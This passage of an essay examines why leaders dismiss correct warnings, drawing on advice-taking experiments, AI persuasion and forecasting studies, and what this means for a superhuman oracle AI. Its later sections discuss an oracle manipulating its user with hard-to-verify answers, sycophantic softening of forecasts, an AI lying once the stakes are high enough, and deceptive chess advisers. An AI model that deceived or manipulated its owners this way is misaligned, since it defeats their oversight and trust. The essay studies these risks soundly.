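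He thinks people favour their own estimates because they know their own reasons but can't see the adviser's. People who know more can think of more reasons for their own answer, which fits his finding that the more accurate half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the other half. The explanation also fits the case of the European governments that had to take the American warnings of 2022 partly on trust.

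If hidden reasons are the problem, people should listen more when they can see how much the adviser knows. Schultze and Chen (2025) tested something close to this in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*. They asked 83 German students to estimate the yearly rainfall in Asian cities from up to five imprecise measurements. The students then saw a simulated colleague's estimate and how many measurements it was based on. When both had the same number of measurements, the students gave the advice a weight of 0.44, much closer to equal weighting (0.5) than Yaniv's figure. When the students had no measurements and the colleague had at least one, the weight should have been 1 but was 0.89.

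So people do defer when it is clear that they know nothing and the adviser knows something. Golda Meir saw herself in roughly that position in October 1973, and her deference to her experts contributed to Israel being caught by surprise. Stalin and Zelenskyy, however, each thought they understood the enemy's intentions at least as well as the people warning them.

An average weight can also hide very different responses. The average is 27 per cent whether everyone moves 27 per cent of the way towards the advice or 27 people out of 100 adopt it and the other 73 ignore it. In a second study, Schultze and Chen gave the same task to 149 German and 142 Chinese students. The average weights were 0.37 for the Germans and 0.44 for the Chinese, but the Germans most often ignored the advice, while the Chinese most often moved halfway towards it. When a single leader has to decide, it matters a great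 deal how that leader responds.

### Advice that is far from one's own view

Yaniv's other two experiments varied the distance between the advice and the student's first answer. In one, he gave 48 students real estimates by other people that were on average 24, 50 or 94 years away from their own. In the other, a computer generated advice for 76 other students by adding a fixed number of years, between 15 and 75, to their first answers or subtracting it from them.

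| Distance of the advice | 48 students, more accurate half | 48 students, less accurate half | 76 students, more accurate half | 76 students, less accurate half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Intermediate | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Far | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

The more accurate students gave advice less weight the further it was from their own answer. Yaniv suggests that they took a large disagreement to mean that the adviser was wrong, whereas students who knew less were more willing to doubt their own answers. Discounting distant advice was often reasonable for the more accurate students, because someone whose answers are usually close to the truth has grounds to doubt an answer far from theirs. But the same habit will mislead an expert on the rare occasion when the distant answer is right.

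Later work has only partly confirmed this pattern. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, point out that three categories of distance are too few to reveal a curve. In their first experiment, 27 students estimated the distances between European capitals and received advice that differed from their answers by between 5 and 75 per cent, in steps of five. The weight they gave the advice was low when it was very near their own answers, rose steeply as the difference grew, and then declined slowly. A second experiment, in which 31 students estimated the calories in food, gave the same result, and Schultze and Chen found the same curve in estimates of rainfall.

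Near advice had low weight because students often saw no need to change an answer that someone had roughly confirmed. In the first experiment, they kept their answer about 80 per cent of the time when the advice was closest. Although distant advice had less weight, it moved their answers further in absolute terms. Yaniv's figures likewise imply that his more accurate students moved their answers roughly 8 years towards advice 24 years away, and roughly 16 years towards advice 94 years away.

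Advice close to a student's own answer also made the student more confident. Yet the computer had produced the advice by raising or lowering that answer by a percentage, so it contained no information about the true distance. Zeira made a similar mistake on the last morning before the 1973 war, when he took reassurance from an American view that was based on his own estimate.

Underweighting of distant advice may not be enough to explain why leaders dismissed accurate warnings. Suppose the prime minister in the earlier example puts the chance of attack at 2 per cent and her intelligence service tells her it is 60 per cent. If she gives this advice a weight of only 0.17, as Yaniv's more accurate students did with advice far from their own estimates, her estimate rises to about 12 per cent, more than twice the 5 per cent at which she should mobilise. To stay below 5 per cent, she would have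 to give the advice a weight of less than about 0.05.

The calculation is rough, because people may not treat probabilities of war as they treat historical dates, but it suggests that ordinary underweighting is too mild to explain Stalin's reaction to Merkulov's report. He gave the report a weight of about zero, which looks more like a decision that the source was false than a cautious compromise. Ordinary underweighting better explains why some leaders take half measures, as Dayan did after King Hussein's warning.

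A warning may also be far from everyone else's view. Harries, Yaniv and Harvey found in *Combining advice* that people discount an extreme opinion when they see it alongside a few others. Discounting it works well if the others reached their views separately, but badly if they all share one assumption, as most senior Israeli officers did about Hamas in 2023.

### Advice from machines

The students in the rainfall task knew that their simulated colleague was a computer program, and they still gave its advice too little weight. But they also knew that it imitated an average participant, so they had no reason to think it was smarter than they were. Other experiments have tested more directly whether people distrust machines.

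Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, let people choose whether to stake their bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so make mistakes, were less willing to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human. They seem to have forgiven the human's errors more easily than the model's.

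In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found that participants gave the same numerical advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from people. This is compatible with the apparently opposite result above, because these participants mostly had not seen the algorithm fail. People may begin by trusting a machine and lose that trust quickly. That would be a problem for a source of warnings, since even a good one produces several false alarms for every attack.

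Logg and her colleagues also tested national security professionals who made forecasts as part of their work. These professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, and this made their forecasts less accurate. Yaniv similarly found that students who knew more gave advice less weight. Those students were in fact better at the task, however, while the professionals' experience may have raised their confidence more than their skill.

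In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, a military task. Participants could revise their answers after advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The results suggest that trust in AI varies with familiarity, but the participants were members of the public, so the study is weaker evidence of how officers would behave.

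### How confident are officials?

A person who is too sure of an opinion will tend to give advice too little weight, so it matters whether officials are overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Some judgments were about facts, and others were forecasts, such as the chance that Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by a given date. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident. According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), this was true of civilians and soldiers, men and women, and Americans and non-Americans, and the general public has the same bias.

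Overconfidence could do more damage than underweighting a warning. Suppose the prime minister's evidence justifies a 10 per cent prior probability of attack, but she is overconfident and puts it at 2 per cent. A warning with a likelihood ratio of 9 would raise a 10 per cent prior to 50 per cent. Because she starts at 2 per cent, she will reach only 15.5 per cent, even if she gives the warning the correct weight.

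Friedman also found that officials were especially prone to false positives, meaning that they too readily judged things to be true. This bias could make them believe too many warnings, but it could also make them too quick to accept a reassuring claim such as "Hamas is deterred." The study measured officials' judgments, not their responses to advice, so it cannot show which effect would be stronger.

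More encouragingly, two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' performance. It is less clear whether the improvement lasts, or whether the training would still help an official who has publicly committed himself to a theory.

### How well AI systems persuade

In most of these experiments the adviser gives only a number, but language models can also give arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

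In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. They moved participants by 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did, while the AI systems moved them by about 13.

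Among people who began by opposing the proposal, the group most relevant to unwelcome advice, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. AI's lead was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

These shifts look smaller when measured as a share of the distance to the advice, as in the advice experiments. If full agreement, at 100, counts as the advice, someone who starts at 40 and moves up 13 points has covered about 22 per cent of the distance. Yaniv's students moved at least as far towards a stranger's guess, although opinions about policy are probably harder to change than guesses about dates.

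AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come mostly from how much information it supplies. The systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was wrong.

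This seriously weakens the hope that better persuasion would have saved the leaders in the earlier cases. A system that can persuade a leader of a true warning with 37 claims can do the same for a false one. The officials who accepted the mistaken Iraq estimate of 2002 did not need a more persuasive adviser. A leader impressed by the number of claims also repeats the mistake of counting Stalin's 87 warnings without asking how many were independent.

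Persuasion affected behaviour as well as opinions. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7.

But most of the effect on opinions wore off. Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An AI might therefore persuade a leader who has to decide tomorrow, but the effect might not last if he has to keep reserves mobilised for months while other advisers complain about the cost.

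### What the laboratory leaves out

Yaniv paid his students about 30 cents for each answer that was better than average. Higher stakes might make people consider advice more carefully, but in the historical cases they also made leaders afraid to believe a warning, because they might then have to call up reservists or risk provoking Germany. Students faced no such consequences when they revised their estimates of when the Suez Canal opened. The experiments on estimates also measure only what people say they believe, so they cannot detect someone who believes a warning but fails to act, or someone who doubts it but sensibly takes precautions.

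The participants also had little reason to suspect a lie. In most of the experiments on estimates, the adviser was supposedly another participant with nothing to gain by misleading them. Stalin did have reason to suspect deception, so a weight below 0.5 would not by itself have been evidence that he was making a mistake.

Yaniv's students also had no careers at stake. He notes that they answered in private and did not have to justify themselves, admit past errors or save face. He argues that such motives therefore cannot explain his results, which seems right. But his results also leave out much of what mattered in 1973, when Zeira had staked his reputation on the Concept and may also have had an unusual need for closure. People with a public position to defend would probably revise their views less in response to advice than his students did.

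More time could make people either more or less likely to believe an accurate warning. Experimental participants have minutes and usually cannot check anything. Nimitz had about three weeks before Midway, which was long enough to test the warning with a false report of a water shortage. Stalin had months, but during that time several predicted dates passed without an attack. An experiment closer to these conditions would give officials conflicting reports over several days, let some sources lie, and charge the officials for every precaution. It would also have to include many scenarios in which no attack comes, because otherwise the participants would soon learn to believe every warning.

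## What the cases predict for advice from a superhuman AI

The five cases and the experiments suggest an argument about how much an oracle AI would help its owner:

1. An oracle AI gives a large advantage only where its advice differs from what the owner would have done anyway.
2. Such advice usually contradicts something the owner believes.
3. Leaders have often rejected correct advice that contradicted their beliefs.
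4. The owner will therefore lose part of the advantage.

Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, comes close to this argument in *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026). He writes that AI cannot overcome closed minds, and his main example is the Israeli intelligence chief's certainty in 1973 that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal. The columnist Harlan Ullman writes in The Hill that he thinks groupthink would have prevailed in 2003 even if an AI had predicted that disaster would follow the disbanding of the Iraqi army. Neither offers evidence of how leaders treat advice from machines, so the argument is an inference from how they have treated advice from people.

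### How strong the premises are

The first premise is nearly true by definition, since advice that changes no decision can only save time or add confidence. It implies that a leader can follow almost all of an oracle's advice and still lose much of its value. Suppose a president makes 200 decisions with an oracle that is always right. She would have made 190 of them the same way without it, and she rejects its advice on five of the other ten. She has followed the oracle 97.5 per cent of the time but lost half of what it could have added, or more if those five were the important ones.

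AI forecasting already offers an example of accurate advice that adds little. A forecast that copies a market price can be accurate, but it adds nothing for someone who can already see the price. ForecastBench, a public test of AI and human forecasters, shows them the current market price on some questions. *The copier line*, a pseudonymous post (Dominus, 2026), reports that ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 2026 and that none had beaten those prices by more than luck could explain.

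Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. An AI's owner who doubts its new engine design, for example, can build the engine. *From Superinelligence*, a reader's notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, mentions such answers as a way to use even an untrustworthy oracle. Arbital's *Oracle* is less hopeful about the safest kind of checkable answer. It suggests that people might safely build a system that reports whether a theorem has a proof, but that nobody can see how to save the world with it. A warning of attack is much harder to check, because only the attack fully confirms it. The argument therefore applies mostly to forecasts of what other people will do.

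The second premise is too strong. Advice can also differ from the owner's plans because it contains a fact the owner lacked. Nimitz learned from intercepts in May 1942 that Japan planned to attack Midway, and he had no theory that ruled this out. A superhuman AI would probably contradict its owner's basic assumptions more often than human advisers do, since it would understand more than they can, but nobody knows how often.

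The five cases give little support for the word "often" in the third premise. Few of the leaders clearly rejected a specific warning, and a study of disasters can't show how often leaders do so. The conclusion still holds, because it requires only that this sometimes happens, but it doesn't establish how large the loss will be. Human advisers lose influence in the same way, so an owner could waste much of an oracle's advice and still be far better off than a rival without an oracle.

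### Causes of disbelief that an AI would weaken

An AI would not risk being shot or denied promotion, so the fear that shaped Golikov's summaries would not affect its answers in the same way. But officials would still choose the questions and deliver the answers to the leader. An official could attach a reassuring note to an alarming forecast, as Golikov did, unless the leader read the forecast first.

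An AI would help most by connecting scattered reports. With access to all the files, it could have linked Tokyo's grid of Pearl Harbor to the missing carriers in minutes, or Hamas's 2022 attack plan to its earlier versions. Brenner doubts that it would have that access, because of secrecy rules, legal limits and the difficulty of spying on countries such as North Korea. He also expects AI to add more invented reports to the files. In a longer article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026), he predicts that AI will improve short-term political forecasting without eliminating strategic surprise.

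Current systems may also underreact to new evidence. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites 2025 research in which language models usually changed their forecasts too little, and did so inconsistently. Zlotnick described much the same fault in people. A superhuman system would presumably not have this fault.

Lack of time to explain would also matter less. Fitin had one audience with Stalin and gave one answer about his source. An AI could answer questions for as long as the leader wanted, and it could address the leader's own objection instead of repeating the general case. In early 2022, for example, an adviser who understood both armies could have agreed with the French and Germans that an invasion would go badly, and explained why Putin expected it to succeed.

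### Causes that it would leave in place

Better evidence from an AI wouldn't make it cheaper to call up reserves. A president who fears that acting on a warning will cause panic, collapse the currency or provoke a neighbour would have the same fears if the warning came from an AI. Leaders would also still have political reasons to want a different answer. The warnings of 2023 would have been just as inconvenient for Netanyahu's coalition if an AI had written them.

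Leaders would also still find it hard to believe that an enemy is about to do something foolish. Brenner recalls that in 1941 senior American officers refused to war-game an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought such an attack too improbable. He links this to Michael Handel's paradox that the riskier an operation looks, the less the victim expects it, and so the less risky it becomes. An AI could help a little by basing its forecasts on what the enemy believes instead of on what would be sensible. But the leader would then have to accept that the AI knows the enemy's false beliefs, which is also hard to check.

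### Causes that it might make worse

In 2022, Europeans had to take American sources on trust. The owner of a superhuman AI might see every source and still be unable to follow the AI's reasoning. People seem to discount advice partly because they can't see the reasons for it, so the owner could give less weight to the most valuable advice.

The owner would also have grounds for suspicion. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) points out that an oracle can influence the world only through its user, and could do so by giving hard-to-verify answers that serve a plan the user doesn't know about. A leader who has read this literature has a reason to reject any unwelcome answer. A leader whose country rents its AI from a foreign company has a simpler reason, which is that the advice comes from a foreign source, as did the British warnings that Stalin distrusted.

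In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke describe two designs that would reduce the danger of manipulation. A "counterfactual" oracle receives its reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. A "low-bandwidth" oracle can choose only from a short list of permitted answers.

The counterfactual design suits warnings of attack unusually well. It forecasts what would happen if nobody read the forecast, so the government would learn whether its neighbour would attack if the country were not warned. If the government then prepared and the neighbour backed down, the forecast would not have been wrong. But to train the system, the government would sometimes have to leave an answer unread. Suppose it left one monthly answer in 100 unread, and attacks were coming in 20 months out of every 1,000, as in the earlier example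 of the prime minister. An unread answer would then coincide with an attack about once in 400 years, so the system would have to learn from more common events.

A low-bandwidth oracle, which can answer only "attack" or "no attack", has little room to manipulate anyone, but it also can't explain its answers. The safest oracle might therefore be among the least believed. This is an inference from the experiments on advice, since nobody seems to have tested these designs on leaders.

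An AI could also be too agreeable. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. A system trained this way might soften unwelcome forecasts, as Golikov did out of fear. Its owner could then ask several similar systems and mistake agreement caused by their shared training for independent confirmation. Brenner expects competing systems to disagree, but thinks surprise would become more likely if a government's systems did reach a consensus.

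### An invented example

Suppose a president's country has been on friendly terms with its neighbour for thirty years. On 1 May, her government's oracle AI estimates a 70 per cent chance that the neighbour will invade within ten days, and names the river crossing the invaders will use. The neighbour really is planning this.

At the first point of failure, collection, the AI needs both information and a question. The president's spies don't watch the armies of friendly countries, and the AI answers only when asked. It gives the warning only because officials ask it every morning which country is most likely to attack within a month, and how. For four years it has answered that no attack was likely. The AI does best at the second point, recognition. Its evidence comes from rail timetables, fuel contracts, blood supplies and cancelled leave. Each item has an innocent explanation, and no analyst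 would have thought of putting them together.

The forecast takes three days to reach the president. The duty officer assumes that the software is faulty, which is sensible because software faults are more common than invasions by friendly countries. She rewords the question and gets the same answer. Engineers look for a fault, and the report the president receives describes the forecast as an "anomaly under review".

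Before the alarm, the president thought the chance of an invasion was about one in 1,000. Her experts believe that the AI would give such an alarm before 90 per cent of real attacks, but in only one quiet month in 1,000. If she trusted them completely, she would put the chance at about 47 per cent. But she also thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that someone has tampered with the AI, or that it has aims of its own, and that it would have raised the alarm whether or not an attack was coming. That suspicion alone lowers her estimate to just under 2 per cent. Her foreign minister, who had dinner with his counterpart last week, thinks even this is too high. A second AI agrees with the first, but the same company built both, so they may share the same problem.

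More argument would help her much less than a prediction she can check with her own people, as the Americans checked the meaning of "AF" before Midway. She asks the AI for ten things that should happen within two days if the invasion is coming, and picks one herself so that a saboteur can't choose a sign that was going to appear anyway. She picks the prediction that two bridging battalions will leave their barracks, and her military attaché drives past and finds them gone. If she thinks this is 20 times as likely before an attack as in an ordinary week, her estimate of the chance of invasion rises to about 26 per cent.

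Five days are left, and the warning can still fail at the last stage, the president's response. A 26 per cent chance of invasion would justify mobilising if the harm from mobilising were only 5 per cent of the loss it averted. But a visible mobilisation would end the alliance if the AI were wrong, and she would have to tell parliament that a computer had suggested it. Instead, she disperses her aircraft, recalls border troops from leave and puts guards on the bridges. The neighbour notices the guards and postpones the invasion. The tenth of May passes quietly, a newspaper reports that the president nearly went to war over a software error, and the AI's next warning will be trusted less than this one was.

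With other numbers, she might have mobilised or done nothing. But people behaving sensibly could use up three of the ten days' warning that an accurate forecast gave, and a 5 per cent suspicion could remove most of the forecast's influence.

### Would a good record earn trust?

People might learn to trust an oracle by watching it succeed, as Nimitz learned to trust Layton and Rochefort. AI forecasters now have a public track record, and it improved quickly in 2026.

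In February Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, announced that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI but that AI was on track to pass them by mid-2027. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review covering Metaculus's analyses up to May, reports that a team of these professionals led a team of the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons, though one of the leads could have been chance. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

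Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity because the institute compared the newest AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters had made in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating. An earlier model's forecasts had correlated almost perfectly, at 0.994, with the market prices it was shown. Some questions were unlike anything a government would ask, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the dispute, but the institute acknowledges the problem with the old human forecasts and planned a new round for the autumn. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI firm Preseen, likewise treats tournament wins as closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests. AI systems are probably about as good as the best people, but not yet superhuman, on short-term questions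 with plenty of data.

Such a record may carry over only partly to surprise attacks. If attacks come in 2 per cent of months, a system that never predicts one is right 98 per cent of the time. A high score on ordinary questions may even come from habits that work badly for rare events. *Tetlock Among the Machines* attributes much of AI's strength to its ability to base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a survey of bot makers in which nearly half of the top 15 capped their bots' probabilities so that one confident mistake could not ruin the score. Both habits make sense in a tournament, but they would weaken a warning about something that has never happened before.

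Brenner gives the example of Cuba in 1962, when CIA analysts without recent photographs concluded that the Soviet Union had not sent offensive missiles there, because it had never done such a thing. He thinks a system trained on the past would tend to make the same mistake. Forecasts about AI itself provide some modern evidence for this. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year.

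A leader also needs answers to conditional questions, such as whether the neighbour would call off the attack if she moved two brigades. AI systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared. The institute's researchers are now using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study cause and effect, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

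So a track record would have to come from events that resemble attacks but are more common, such as border raids, coups and sudden troop movements. Developers can also give a system only the information available before some past event and see what it would have predicted. They can rerun the forecast without one suspect report, which nobody could do with Golikov. But this method has a serious flaw, because models trained on later history can't reliably keep it out of their forecasts, as *AI forecasting in 2026* and *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* both point out. A fair test needs events from after the training data ends, or secret files the model has never seen. Even then, an AI with its own aims could answer honestly until a question was important enough to lie about, like Axelrod's double agent.

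Governments' own experience can't yet show how leaders respond to an AI's warning of attack, because little of it is public. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes AI spreading into new military and intelligence uses. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based on interviews with senior national security leaders, treats states' understanding of their strategic environment as one of the main things that AI will change. *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in Hürriyet Daily News, mentions that the forecasting firm Mantic has worked for the British government, but not what it forecast.

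### Could the AI simply persuade them?

A superhuman adviser might argue so well that no leader could resist. The persuasion experiments make this plausible, but they also give a leader reason to discount her own conviction, because she can't judge from a brilliant argument whether the AI is honest. Brenner adds that a persuasive machine with a point of view could itself be surprised, and would then argue very well for its mistaken view.

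*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes a way to study this. Each player gets advice from a program that plays chess better than they do. Some programs are designed to help their player win, and others to make their player lose by giving advice that seems reasonable enough to follow. The players know how likely each kind is but not which kind they have. The paper suggests that if the best policy were always to ignore the advice, that would be a bad sign for using a much more powerful oracle. Chess is a favourable case because a player can at least check a suggested move a few turns ahead.

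### Rivals who listen

Competition might solve the problem of dismissed advice, because countries that take good advice should beat those that don't. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) includes a game that illustrates this advantage. Two players each search one of two places for a treasure. If only one finds it, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise each gets a half. Without advice, each player averages a half. If an AI tells only one player where the treasure is, that player averages three quarters. If it tells both, each gets a half.

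Mattsson and colleagues assume that both players trust the AI, in which case listening gives neither an advantage over the other. If both hear the advice but one ignores it, the player who listens averages three quarters and the other only a quarter.

Mattsson and colleagues also prove a more general result for a large class of games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If an AI's public advice always lets the defender find her best strategy, an attacker who can calculate at least as well as she can will be able to find his. An AI that could warn a country of a surprise attack might similarly help the country's enemy plan one, so listening to it might leave the country no safer.

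Competitors can quickly learn which advice to trust only when results come quickly. Hedge funds are among the quickest to buy AI forecasts, according to Hürriyet Daily News, and they can see within weeks whether a forecast made money. A country may go fifty years between surprise attacks, as Israel did, and by then the leaders who learned from the last one will have retired. Trust in AI advice will therefore probably grow first in finance, and governments may then rely on AI advice about war without checking that the same trust is justified there.

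### Believing too readily

The opposite danger is that leaders will defer to the AI on everything. *AI #197*, a newsletter from December 2026, reports growing recognition that people would face very strong pressure to hand control to a superintelligence once one existed. Some of the cases support this worry. Meir deferred to her experts in 1973, and American leaders accepted a false estimate of Iraq's weapons in 2002.

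The argument about lost advantage would fail if leaders deferred completely, because they would follow every correct warning along with every mistake. But the same leader can defer to the AI on some matters and disbelieve it on others. She might follow it for years on routine matters, accept its assurance that an enemy is deterred, and then reject its advice when it recommends calling up the reserves. She would then be exposed to its false reassurances and lose the benefit of its true warnings. The cases suggest this pattern, since leaders mostly questioned the estimates that would have required sacrifices from them.

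### Responses agreed in advance

The president in the example could decide on modest precautions before any warning arrives. Her government might agree, for instance, to disperse aircraft and check ammunition if the forecast for any neighbour is above 1 per cent, and to meet within two hours to consider a partial call-up if it is above 5 per cent.

Deciding early helps because nobody yet knows which neighbour, political plan or favourite theory a warning will threaten. The finance minister can object to the cost before any warning comes. When one does, officials have to argue only about whether the forecast has passed the agreed figure, and the president's suspicion of the AI matters less. Brenner has doubts about prediction, but he thinks AI can help work out how best to spread limited defences against possible attacks, so it could also help choose the precautions.

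Fixed rules also carry risks. An enemy who learns the thresholds could feed the AI false signals until the aircrews are exhausted, or keep its preparations small enough to stay just below 1 per cent. If two countries both had such rules, one side's precaution might set off the other's alarm, an automatic version of the mutual fear that Schelling described. Automatic responses should therefore use few resources, be easy to reverse and be hard to mistake for an attack. The president should still decide whether to mobilise. If she decides against it, the rules could require her to write down what evidence would change her mind, so that her officials know what to look for.

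### Predictions that could be tested

If the argument is right, officials will give an AI's correct advice less weight when it contradicts an assumption they hold than when it differs just as much from a casual guess. To test this, researchers could ask officials to record their assumptions about several countries, then weeks later give them forecasts from a system whose accuracy the officials know. If the officials followed the forecasts that contradicted their assumptions as readily as the others, the third premise would not hold for AI advice.

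The cases suggest that an AI's good record on ordinary questions is likely to raise officials' trust in its other ordinary forecasts more than their trust in its warning of an attack. Officials are also likely to accept "no attack is coming" more readily than "an attack is coming" from the same AI, even when both forecasts are equally well supported. They are likely to take precautions more often when they agreed to them in advance than when the AI first proposes them along with the warning.

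Researchers could measure the effect of suspicion by varying the share of hostile programs in the chess experiment. It should take a smaller share of hostile programs to make players ignore good advice when the suggested move looks strange than when it looks natural.

Part of the method already exists outside the laboratory. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) sets probabilities from experts, a forecasting community and three companies' AI systems side by side, along with the AI systems' reasoning. A government could keep a similar but secret record for threats to its own country, adding what its leaders believed before they saw each forecast and what they did afterwards. The record would need to include months in which nothing happened. After a few years, it would show whether leaders had followed the AI when it disagreed with them or mainly when it agreed.
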